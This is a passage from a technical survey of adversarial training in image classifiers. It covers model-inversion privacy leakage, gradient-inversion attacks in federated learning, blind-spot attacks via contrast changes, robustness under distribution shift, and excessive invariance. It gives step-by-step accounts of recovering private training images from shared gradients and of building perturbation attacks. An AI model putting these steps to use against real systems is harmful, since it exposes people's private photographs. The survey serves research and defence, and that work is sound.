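| Adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

Better attacks raised every figure but did not change the ranking. The undefended network leaked most under both the standard and the best attack when measured with the standard evaluator, but the adversarially trained networks leaked far more when measured with the robust evaluator. For the network trained at 0.031, the two evaluators' results on the same images differed by 47 percentage points.

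The choice of evaluator also reversed the ranking on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. With the standard attack, the undefended network scored 45.9% and the two adversarially trained ones 41.5% and 26.6%. The robust evaluator gave 51.8%, 71.3% and 73.4% for the same three networks. The ranking also reversed on FaceScrub with a different network design, and with a newer attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features.

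Adapting the attacks made much more difference against some of the privacy defences. The attack's score rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a network defended by negative label smoothing, which disturbs the gradients that the standard attack needs. Such defences had mostly stopped the standard attack from finding information that was still in the network. Under the standard evaluator, adapting the attack raised its score by 17 and 20 points against the adversarially trained networks and by 15 points against the undefended network, so adversarial training is unlikely to have merely obstructed the standard attack.

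### Does a robust evaluator favour robust networks?

The evaluator and the target learn the same task from the same photographs. If they are also trained in the same way, they are likely to rely on similar features. A picture optimised for the target will then tend to raise the evaluator's confidence too, even if the face is not a good likeness.

Ho and colleagues showed this problem in the standard evaluator. They asked Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that can compare pictures, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the standard evaluator accepted 86.8% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 30.3%. On real photographs, Gemini correctly accepted matches of the same person about 94% of the time and rejected different people about 96% of the time.

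In a further test on another network, ResNet-18, they kept only the reconstructions that failed the comparison with real photographs. The standard evaluator still labelled 89% of these as the intended person. When they gave it photographs of strangers, each paired with a random identity, it labelled them as that identity less than 1% of the time. The evaluator was therefore responding to something in the failed reconstructions other than a visible likeness. Non-robust features shared by the target and the evaluator would explain this.

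A robust evaluator should be harder to mislead in this way because small invisible patterns affect it much less. That is a reason to trust its lower score for the undefended network, which moves in the same direction as Gemini's. But its high scores for robust networks could still be wrong, because a picture can have visible features that two robust networks both respond to, such as exaggerated eyebrows, and still not look much like the person.

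There is a hint of this in the figures. The robust evaluator correctly labelled 97.0% of the best reconstructions from the network trained at 0.01, but only 93.3% of real test photographs. The attack probably produced faces with unusually strong versions of the features that the evaluator uses, since a reconstruction can hardly look more like the person than real photographs do. The effect was similar for the undefended network under the standard evaluator, which correctly labelled 96.9% of both the best reconstructions and the real photographs.

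Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth for this reason. Each evaluator's score depends on its own features, and they use the disagreement to show how much a reported leak depends on the choice of evaluator. They also use FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest real photograph of the person. A smaller distance means a closer likeness. Under the standard attack, the distances were 0.806 for the undefended network, 0.758 for the network trained at 0.01 and 0.849 for the one trained at 0.031. With the best attack for each network, they were 0.712, 0.758 and 0.829, so the undefended network now leaked most.

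The evidence so far supports saying that adversarially trained face-recognition networks leak a lot, but not that they leak more than standard ones. Human judges could help settle whether they do, as could a model like Gemini that has not been trained on the private photographs for the same task. Ho and colleagues had no adversarially trained targets in their main comparison, and Smith and colleagues used only automatic measures.

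### How well does robustness predict leakage elsewhere?

The near-perfect fit that Torp and colleagues found did not hold for other kinds of network. Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to 32 networks that had not been used to fit it, including five further privacy defences, the two strengths of adversarial training, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317, and the typical error rose from 5 percentage points to 34.

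They then fitted the formula again on 16 networks of the original kinds and tested it on the same 32:

| Attack | Evaluator | R² on held-out networks | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Best of three | Standard | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Best of three | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Smith and colleagues read this as evidence that the link between robustness and leakage is general, and that weak attacks and a narrow evaluator had hidden it. The results from the better attacks support this reading, because those attacks reduced the error without any change in how the images were scored. The gain from the robust evaluator is more doubtful. A quarter of the held-out networks were adversarially trained, and this evaluator gives such networks much higher scores. If those scores are too high, part of the improved fit is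 an artefact of the measurement.

Even the best-case error, about 16 points, is too large for a developer to estimate one network's leakage from its robustness. Most of the improvement over the published formula, from 0.317 to 0.598, came from refitting it on a different set of networks, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. The tendency seems to hold for networks that range from unusually fragile to ordinary, but whether it holds for more robust networks depends on the evaluator.

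### Federated learning exposes individual images

In federated learning, many participants train a shared network without handing over their data. The server sends each participant the current network, and the participant sends back only the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, computed on a batch of its own images. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, asked what a malicious or hacked server could learn from this gradient. The attacker tries to recover the actual images in the latest batch, and a general likeness of a class would not count as success.

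Earlier attacks searched for a set of images that would produce the same gradient. They worked for one image or a handful, but the gradient is an average over the batch, and with hundreds of images it is hard to separate one from another. Zhang and colleagues got around this by looking at the network's last layer, which has a separate list of weights for each class. It multiplies those weights by r, the list of features that the earlier layers have computed from the image. If p is the network's confidence in each class, the gradient from a single image with label y is

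−(1 − p_y) · r for the weights of the correct class y

p_k · r for the weights of any other class k

Either way, the gradient is a multiple of r. If only one image in the batch has label y, the gradient for that class is a large negative multiple of that image's features, plus a small positive contribution from every other image. The attack goes like this:

1. Find the classes whose gradients contain negative numbers. The features themselves are never negative in common network designs, so a negative number indicates that the batch contains an image of that class.
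2. For each of those classes, take the gradient, with its sign reversed, as an estimate of the image's features.
3. Start from a random image and adjust its pixels until the network computes nearly the same features from it.

Adversarial training helps with the second step because it lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, which makes 1 − p_y larger. The benefit should be greatest for images that a standard network finds easy. Suppose a batch has 256 images from 1,000 classes, and the network is 99% confident in the correct label for one image and 70% confident for each of the others. If the remaining confidence is spread evenly over the wrong classes, the easy image contributes 0.01 to its own class's gradient, while the other 255 contribute about 0.08 in total, so their features dominate. If perturbation lowers the confidence to 30% for every image, the first image contributes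 0.70 and the others about 0.18, so the first image's features dominate.

The third step benefits from the robust features discussed above. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, many meaningless images will have the right features. An adversarially trained network's features correspond more closely to what is visible, so matching them tends to produce a picture like the original. (Strictly, the attacker recovers the perturbed version of the image, but that looks almost the same.)

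Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 1,000 classes, in batches of 256. Using ResNet-18, they restored the features almost perfectly for about 3,500 photographs when the network was adversarially trained, and for fewer than 1,000 when it was not. A larger training budget made the features easier to restore. A less accurate network design also did, perhaps because such networks resist the perturbations less well and end up with lower confidence. Near-perfect restorations from robust networks ranged from about 1,000 for a very wide ResNet to 4,000 for VGG16.

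The final images reconstructed from the robust networks often showed the object clearly, and one even included the branches around a bird. Those from standard networks were mostly uninterpretable patterns. On a measure of visual difference, where lower is better, the new attack scored 0.442 against a robust ResNet-50 with batches of 256. The best earlier attack scored 0.484 against the same design with batches of only 8.

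These figures were obtained under conditions that favour the attacker. Each photograph appeared in five different batches, and the researchers counted only the best result. They also assumed that no two images in a batch had the same label. In a random batch of 256 from 1,000 equally common classes, about 22% of the images would share a label with another, and their features would be mixed together. The problem would be far worse with ten classes. Finally, each participant sent a gradient after a single training step, whereas real participants may take several before reporting back.

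Even so, the comparison between the two kinds of training is fairer than in the face-recognition studies, because the researchers had the original photographs and could measure directly how close the recovered features were, without a second classifier to judge the likeness. The leak also comes from a different source, the gradients sent during training, so it can occur even if the finished network has not memorized the images.

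## Which ordinary inputs does adversarial training leave unprotected?

Adversarial training protects inputs that resemble the training data much better than inputs that don't, even when the network classifies both correctly. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected inputs include many ordinary test photographs, and changes in contrast, weather or style leave many more unprotected. Training on extra images has reduced the problem considerably but not removed it.

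### Measuring distance from the training data

Zhang and colleagues, who named blind spots, suspected that robustness fades as inputs get further from the training images. To test this, they needed a way to measure distance. Comparing pixels works badly, because moving a digit slightly to the left changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. They instead compared the features h(x) that a late layer of a network computes from an image x. The distance from a test image to the training set is

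D(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

where the sum runs over the k training images whose features are nearest to those of x, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance. They set k to 5. If the five nearest training images are at distances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, then D is 4.

In adversarially trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the attack tended to succeed more often on test images further from the training set. The tests used only images that the network had classified correctly. The trend was similar whether distance was measured with features from a standard network or a robust one. On CIFAR-10, it also held when distance was measured to the nearest 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

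Zhang and colleagues then compared whole datasets using the average distance and the K-L divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The two distributions here were the features of the training images and those of the test images.

| Dataset | Budget | K-L divergence | Average distance | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.423 | 86.1% | 6.4% |
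| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.399 | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.672 | 87.0% | 37.9% |

CIFAR-10 fits the theory, with the largest value on both measures and the highest attack success. (The 37.9% is probably too low. In Mądry and colleagues' own test of their CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD fooled about 48% of the images that it otherwise classified correctly.)

The comparison between the other two datasets is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Fashion-MNIST is easier to defend than MNIST because its data is more concentrated, but they limited the attacker to perturbations a third as large on Fashion-MNIST. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) ran the same experiment on both datasets with the same settings in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, and found Fashion-MNIST harder to defend. PGD fooled about 20% of the correctly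 classified clothing images and only 4% of the digits.

### The blind-spot attack on MNIST

Images far from the training set might differ from nearer ones in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues also took ordinary test images and changed them on purpose. They wrote each pixel value x on a scale from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white) and replaced it with

x′ = αx + β

A value of α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the whole image. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, black becomes −0.35 and white becomes 0.35. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the black background rises from 0 to 0.15 and the white ink falls from 1 to 0.85. The digit looks slightly washed out, but a person can still read it easily.

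The attack goes like this:

1. Change the contrast and brightness of a test digit.
2. Check that the network still classifies it correctly.
3. Search for the smallest perturbation of the changed digit that makes the network's answer wrong.
4. Count the attack as a success if no pixel value in that perturbation exceeds the limit.

Adversarial training used a perturbation limit of 0.3, which can also be applied to the lower-contrast digits. Lowering the contrast brings ink and background closer together, so a perturbation of 0.3 is larger relative to the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a stricter limit of 0.3α. At α = 0.7 the stricter limit is 0.21, which is the same fraction of the contrast as 0.3 is on the original digit.

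| α | β | Background / ink, from 0 to 1 | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 / 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 / 1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
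| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 / 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

At α = 0.7 and β = 0, accuracy on the unattacked digits is 98.4%, no worse than before. Attack success rises from 9.70% to 98.60%, or to 82.45% under the stricter limit.

Neither accuracy nor D reveals the problem. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the distances of the digits at α = 0.7 and β = 0, the plot looked almost the same as the one for the original digits, so they could not reliably use distance to tell the two groups apart. A check of pixel values would catch this particular change, because ordinary MNIST digits have a black background, but it would not catch changes the developer hadn't thought of.

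Certified networks had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained with duality-based verification, using a budget of 0.1. Scaling the test images' pixel values by α = 0.9 and then adding β = 0.05 lowered accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.4%, but it raised attack success from 2.15% to 86.35%, or 80.7% under the stricter limit. They also attacked a network trained with distributional adversarial training, which also provides a guarantee, using a Euclidean budget of 2. The same change raised attack success on that network from 12.2% to 58.9%.

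The proofs are still correct, because a proof for one digit doesn't cover a paler copy outside its budget. A developer could run the verifier on every new input, and it would not certify any digit for which a successful attack exists. However, this would leave a large share of readable digits uncertified.

### Is distance really the cause?

The failed attempt at detection counts against Zhang and colleagues' explanation. They define blind spots as inputs far from the training images in feature space, but by their own measure the washed-out digits are hardly any further away than the originals. Feature distance therefore can't explain why attack success rose tenfold.

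Pixel values explain much better why adversarial training leaves washed-out digits unprotected. Ordinary MNIST digits have a black background, which an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise to 0.30 at most, so adversarial training hardly ever includes a brighter one. The background of a washed-out digit is already grey, so the attacker can raise it past 0.30. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, for example, it starts at 0.05 and can reach 0.32 even under the stricter limit of 0.27.

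Across all 13 results for the adversarially trained MNIST network, attack success rises with the brightest background value the attacker can reach. It is 9.7% at 0.30, 15% at 0.32, 52% at 0.34, 82% at 0.36, about 94% at 0.40 and 99.95% at 0.51. The same ordering holds for the certified MNIST network, which has a smaller budget, and very nearly holds for the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network. Fading of the ink can't be the main cause, because when β is positive the ink is still pure white and the attack works even better.

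A network would behave this way if it had learned to threshold pixels, for example by treating every value below about 0.33 as black. This would fully protect ordinary digits, because no allowed perturbation can raise a black pixel to that value, but it would not work once the background starts at 0.15. Ding and colleagues found indirect support for this explanation by rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 before training. A certified network for these digits had a provable upper bound of 3.0% on its error under attack, compared with 37.7% for the same method on ordinary MNIST. When they instead blurred the edges of the digits, which adds grey pixels, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell from 95.1% to 83.1%.

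None of this proves that Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network uses thresholds, because any network whose protection ended abruptly just past the training budget would give similar results. Either way, the extreme figures are due in large part to MNIST's uniform black background. Photographs have no such background, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a small change in contrast would matter for them.

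#### Are distant inputs simply harder?

Some inputs are harder to protect however a network is trained, so a drop in robustness on those inputs would not be a gap in adversarial training's coverage. Training a new network on the changed images tests whether this explains the drop. Ding and colleagues ran this test for several kinds of change, and the result depended on the kind of change.

Lower contrast does not seem to make digits harder to classify robustly. After training on MNIST digits with α between 0.93 and 0.97, robust accuracy was about 95%, the same as on the originals. When the digits were first rounded to black and white, robust accuracy was still 98.5% with α lowered to 0.79. At α = 0.7 and β = 0, an attacker with the full budget of 0.3 can raise the background only to 0.45 and lower the ink only to 0.55, so a classifier that rounds at 0.5 would recover every pixel that was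 fully black or white.

Other changes do make images harder to classify under attack. On the most heavily blurred digits, standard accuracy was practically unchanged at 99.0%, but robust accuracy was 12 points lower, even when the network was trained on them. Ding and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 when they pushed pixel values towards the extremes, which makes the photographs look garish. Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 85.4% to 79.9%. Making the photographs brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably, although a standard network did about equally well on all versions.

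The trend with distance on unmodified CIFAR-10 images could likewise reflect difficulty. Even when the network correctly classifies a photograph unlike anything in the training set, its confidence is probably low, and a smaller perturbation can change a low-confidence prediction. Zhang and colleagues excluded misclassified images but did not compare near and distant images with equal confidence. Their MNIST experiment avoids most of this problem because it uses the same digits before and after the change.

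#### Is the attack outside the stated threat?

Measured from the original digit, the attack exceeds the training budget of 0.3. At α = 0.7 and β = 0, washing out the digit raises each black pixel by 0.15, and the attacker can add up to another 0.21, for a total of 0.36. Every other row with altered images in the table also exceeds the budget. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 is not meant to withstand changes that large, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack goes beyond the threat that such training considers.

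But a washed-out digit need not be an altered copy of a full-contrast original. It may come from a pale pen or a badly adjusted scanner. An attacker who then changes it by 0.21 stays well within the perturbation budget. Whether the attack is fair therefore depends on which inputs a user takes the robustness claim to cover. The attack disproves the claim if the claim covers any legible digit that the network classifies correctly, but not if it covers only digits like those in the MNIST test set.

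#### Would data augmentation fix it?

Training on digits with many contrasts would probably fix this blind spot, given how well Ding and colleagues' retrained networks did. Correcting the contrast before classification might also work. Stretching a digit with α = 0.7 back to full contrast turns a perturbation of 0.21 into one of 0.3, the size used in training. However, an attacker could try to interfere with the correction.

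Zhang and colleagues accept that augmentation may remove some blind spots but argue that nobody can list every way an image might vary. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, for example, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of the ImageNet training images and fine-tuned three networks on them. The networks also resisted patterns with a different structure, but not patterns in new colours.

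### Photographs from other sources and conditions

Robustness also falls sharply on photographs that differ from the training data in ordinary ways. The broadest evidence comes from *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 706 robust models. For CIFAR-10, it used four other collections of photographs or drawings with the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. The attacks on these images had the same budget as those used in training, so only the starting images were unfamiliar.

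Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models and 27 points for ImageNet models. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255. "Correct but vulnerable" is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds, calculated from the two accuracies. Each cell gives the result on ordinary test images, then on shifted ones. The last column instead gives average robust accuracy on ordinary images against six kinds of attack that the models were not trained on.

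| Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct but vulnerable | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With generated images | 93.2% / 76.0% | 70.7% / 44.4% | 24% / 42% | 35.8% |
| AWP | 88.2% / 69.8% | 60.1% / 38.2% | 32% / 45% | 31.3% |
| PGD with early stopping | 85.3% / 66.4% | 53.5% / 32.0% | 37% / 52% | 27.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% / 66.5% | 52.6% / 31.6% | 38% / 52% | 26.5% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1% / 66.9% | 53.8% / 32.4% | 37% / 52% | 46.2% |

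Robust accuracy falls partly because accuracy falls, since an image that the model misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust. The fourth column removes this effect by counting only correctly classified images. An attacker can fool the best of these models on 24% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly and 42% of the shifted ones. The extra vulnerable images are blind spots in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and no one had to construct them. The increase is much smaller than on MNIST.

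Reducing contrast was among the most damaging corruptions, lowering the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by 32 points on average. Fog, which also washes out an image, lowered it by 30 points. The largest drop, 38 points, came from switching from photographs to artistic renditions of the same objects. A few models had weaknesses that most others didn't share. Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average but by 46 points for one method, which fell from 22nd to 57th place when Li and colleagues ranked the models on shifted images and unseen attacks together.

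Li and colleagues also found that models that are more robust on ordinary images lose more robustness under a shift. The loss is larger in percentage points, but not as a proportion of the model's original robustness. The model trained with generated images kept 63% of its robust accuracy on shifted images, while the least robust model in their summary, which was trained with a fast method, kept 58%. A model that is more robust on ordinary images is therefore usually more robust on shifted ones too.

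For most kinds of shift, the relationship between robust accuracy on ordinary images and on shifted images is close to a straight line, so Li and colleagues could predict one from the other. Extending the line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images gives 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. They take these as rough upper limits for current methods, but no model is near 100%, so the limits are guesses far beyond the data. The line is more useful for existing models. It would put the best CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists in 2026, with 75.28% robust accuracy, at roughly 48% on shifted images.

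Methods designed to handle corrupted images do not by themselves protect shifted images from attack. The top method on a public leaderboard for corrupted images kept 83.5% accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 images, well above any model in the table, but its robust accuracy there was 0.5%. Combining adversarial training with elaborate data augmentation did raise robust accuracy on shifted images. However, most kinds of augmentation raised it by less than the straight line predicted from the gain on ordinary images, so they did not make robustness carry over any better.

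#### Accuracy without an attacker

Adversarially trained models have had mixed results on shifted images that nobody has attacked. In *Generalist++* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 41.4% of CIFAR-100 images at the highest level of corruption.

Adversarially trained models handle natural changes, such as a new collection of photographs, less well than artificial corruption. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods for improving robustness worked against artificial changes but gave little or no consistent benefit on real ones. A benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), reports that within each network design, more adversarial robustness comes with less robustness to natural changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs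 between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), adversarially trained ImageNet models lost proportionally more accuracy than standard ones on ObjectNet, a test set that breaks the usual links between objects and their surroundings. This suggests that adversarial training itself makes models more vulnerable to some natural changes.

### Perturbations of other kinds

A familiar image can also carry an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. Li and colleagues tested six perturbations. Two were similar to the attack used in training, but one had a larger budget (12/255 instead of 8/255) and the other limited the Euclidean size of the change. The other four were different in kind. One shifted the colours, one bent the image slightly, and two could make any change that was small by a measure of visual similarity.

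Adversarial training protected well against attacks related to the training attack but poorly against others. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 49.4% robust accuracy against the training attack, an average of 45.5% against the two related attacks, and only 19.1% against the other four. Across the CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy against the training attack at 8/255 correlated well with resistance to colour changes, but had almost no correlation with robust accuracy against bending or one of the similarity-based attacks.

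Bending a photograph by a fraction of a pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a light one, a change of far more than 8 levels. The image is then well outside the box that adversarial training protects, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

Developers can train on other perturbations, but they then lose some protection against the usual one:

| Trained against | Accuracy | Usual attack | Four dissimilar attacks |
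|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack (PGD) | 83.4% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| Bending only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Visually similar changes | 71.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| Visually similar changes, with an added penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Four kinds, averaged | 86.8% | 39.9% | 25.0% |

(The first network is a ResNet-18 and the others are the larger ResNet-50, so small differences mean little. Some of the dissimilar attacks are also no longer unseen for networks that trained on them or on something close to them.)

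Training on visually similar changes gives the broadest protection against the dissimilar attacks, but it lowers accuracy against the usual attack by about 20 points and ordinary accuracy by 11. Averaging the loss over four kinds of attack is a weaker compromise because it lowers accuracy against the usual attack by nearly 10 points and raises it by only 6 against the dissimilar group, which includes two of the kinds used in training.

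Hypersphere embedding, the last method in the earlier table, looks like an exception. It makes the network compare the directions of feature vectors and ignore their lengths. Its accuracy against the usual attack is ordinary, at 53.8%, but it averaged 46.2% against the six unseen attacks, which moved it from 70th place to 3rd in the combined ranking. It did no better than similar models on shifted photographs. Li and colleagues ran the attacks with fixed settings, so such an unusual result needs testing with attacks adapted to the method.

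### How far does more training data help?

If sparse training data causes blind spots, more training images should remove some of them. Robust learning needs the extra data anyway, and since 2021 researchers have used diffusion models to generate new images that resemble those in a dataset.

In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training and measured the effect on robust accuracy. They trained a vision transformer, a network design that needs a lot of data, using a pool of 50 million generated images, and tested it against 40-step PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

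| Share of generated images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by 17 points and ordinary accuracy by about as much. The real photographs made little difference once there were enough generated ones. With a larger network and ten times as many passes through the data, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the best result Bunzel lists.

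Blind spots among the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images have shrunk. An attacker could fool Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network on about 48% of the images it classified correctly. For the best model on Bunzel's list, the figure is about 20%, even under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack used in 2017. When *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* excluded images that people could no longer recognise as their original class, the robust accuracy of its best model rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, still well below the 96.5% estimated for people on the same images.

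Closing that gap with more data and larger networks alone looks impractical. The scaling study trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfectly realistic generated images, it is

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D here is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Because a and b are well below 1, each further gain costs more than the last. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Better training methods could lower that figure, since the formula describes only the one they used.

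Accuracy under attack is lower on datasets with fewer examples of each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' best network classified 82.5% of its test images correctly but only 44.1% under attack, so an attacker could fool it on nearly half of the images it got right. The robust CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's comparison average 66.6% without an attack and 32.1% with one. ImageNet models average 73.1% and 46.7%, but the attack budget is only half as large.

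Generated images also help less with inputs unlike the training data. A generator that imitates CIFAR-10 fills gaps between the training images but adds few foggy scenes or drawings. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with generated images still fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on shifted images. Extra data helped with both shifted images and unseen attacks more than the gain on ordinary images would predict. Real images clearly outperformed generated ones only against unseen attacks.

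Training on a much wider range of real photographs improves robustness slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models, most of them not adversarially trained, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on visible changes such as overlaid patterns, corruption and artistic styles, without using the models' gradients. They measured how many of the images a model had classified correctly it got wrong after these changes. That share fell by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers it by about 13 points, and part of that drop may come from network size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and slightly outperformed models that had about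 155 times as much data.

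## Does adversarial training create new weaknesses or only leave old ones?

Adversarial training mostly leaves old weaknesses in place, but it creates at least one new one. A network can become so insensitive to changes in its input that it keeps its answer even when the content of a picture has changed. A weakness counts as new only if a similar network from standard training has it to a lesser degree. Blind spots are not new by this test, because a standard network has almost no protection on any input.

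### Ignoring real changes

Excessive invariance is a model's failure to change its answer when the true content of an input changes. For example, if someone alters an image of a 3 until a person sees a 5, the network still answers 3. This is the opposite of the usual adversarial example, in which the image still looks like a 3 to a person but the network changes its answer.

The same five researchers studied this on MNIST in two papers, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered the digits without using the classifiers they wanted to test:

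1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with a different label.
2. Rotate, shift and resize the training digits slightly, and find the one whose pixels are closest to those of the 8.
3. Change the 8 towards that digit as far as the budget allows.
4. Ask people what the result shows.

One version of the attack limits how much each pixel can change, as usual. Another lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount, and successful attacks of this kind changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. People saw a different digit in 55 of 100 images when the attack changed a few pixels, in 21 when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and in 37 when that limit was 0.4.

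The table shows how often each network agreed with people about what these altered digits now showed.

| MNIST network | A few pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Both adversarially trained networks did worse than the undefended one in every column, but the counts are small. In the middle column, 33% is 7 of 21 digits. The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 paper, the two adversarially trained networks had the same scores, but the undefended baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel changes and on none of the changes limited to 0.3. The network trained at 0.3 was no worse than that baseline.

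A second experiment gives better evidence, and good evidence, that adversarial training creates the weakness, because the researchers varied the training budget themselves. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the same altered digits. Networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often, and even those with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

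#### When the budget is too large

With a large enough perturbation budget, the error is unavoidable. Suppose changing each pixel in an image of a 3 by at most 0.25 can turn it into a 5. A network that is fully robust at a budget of 0.3 must give the same answer for every image within 0.3 of the original, so it must call the 5 a 3. In general, let ε*(x) be the smallest change that gives image x a different true label. If a network labels x correctly and is robust around it with a budget above ε*(x), it must mislabel some altered version of x.

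A smaller budget avoids this error but leaves the network sensitive to larger changes that mean nothing. No single budget solves both problems, because a meaningless change can be larger than a meaningful one. Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Under a perfect measure, two images of the same class would always be closer together than two images of different classes, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying every image correctly.

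The argument also applies to certified training. One certified MNIST network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% against changes of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is wrong when people now see a different digit.

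A network can learn to do this and still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is tidier than handwriting in general. The number of bright pixels, for instance, should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the label fairly well, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't change it. A network can rely on such patterns without losing test accuracy because the test set doesn't contain the altered digits that would expose the mistake.

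#### Can training prevent it?

Data augmentation helps a little. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

Choosing a smaller budget is the more obvious remedy. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and changes of 32/255 can turn an image of one class into an image of another. The usual 8/255 is well below that but may not be completely safe. The 2024 scaling study found that some images altered by AutoAttack at this budget no longer fit their original label, so a network with 100% robust accuracy on them would be excessively invariant.

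### Long paths of unchanged confidence

Networks can also be insensitive to changes far larger than any usual perturbation budget. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned one photograph, such as a goose, into another, such as a dog, while the network kept classifying the image as a goose with high confidence. They call the final images blind spots. The network misclassifies these images, but it correctly classifies the inputs in Zhang and colleagues' blind spots.

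Their algorithm, level set traversal, works like this:

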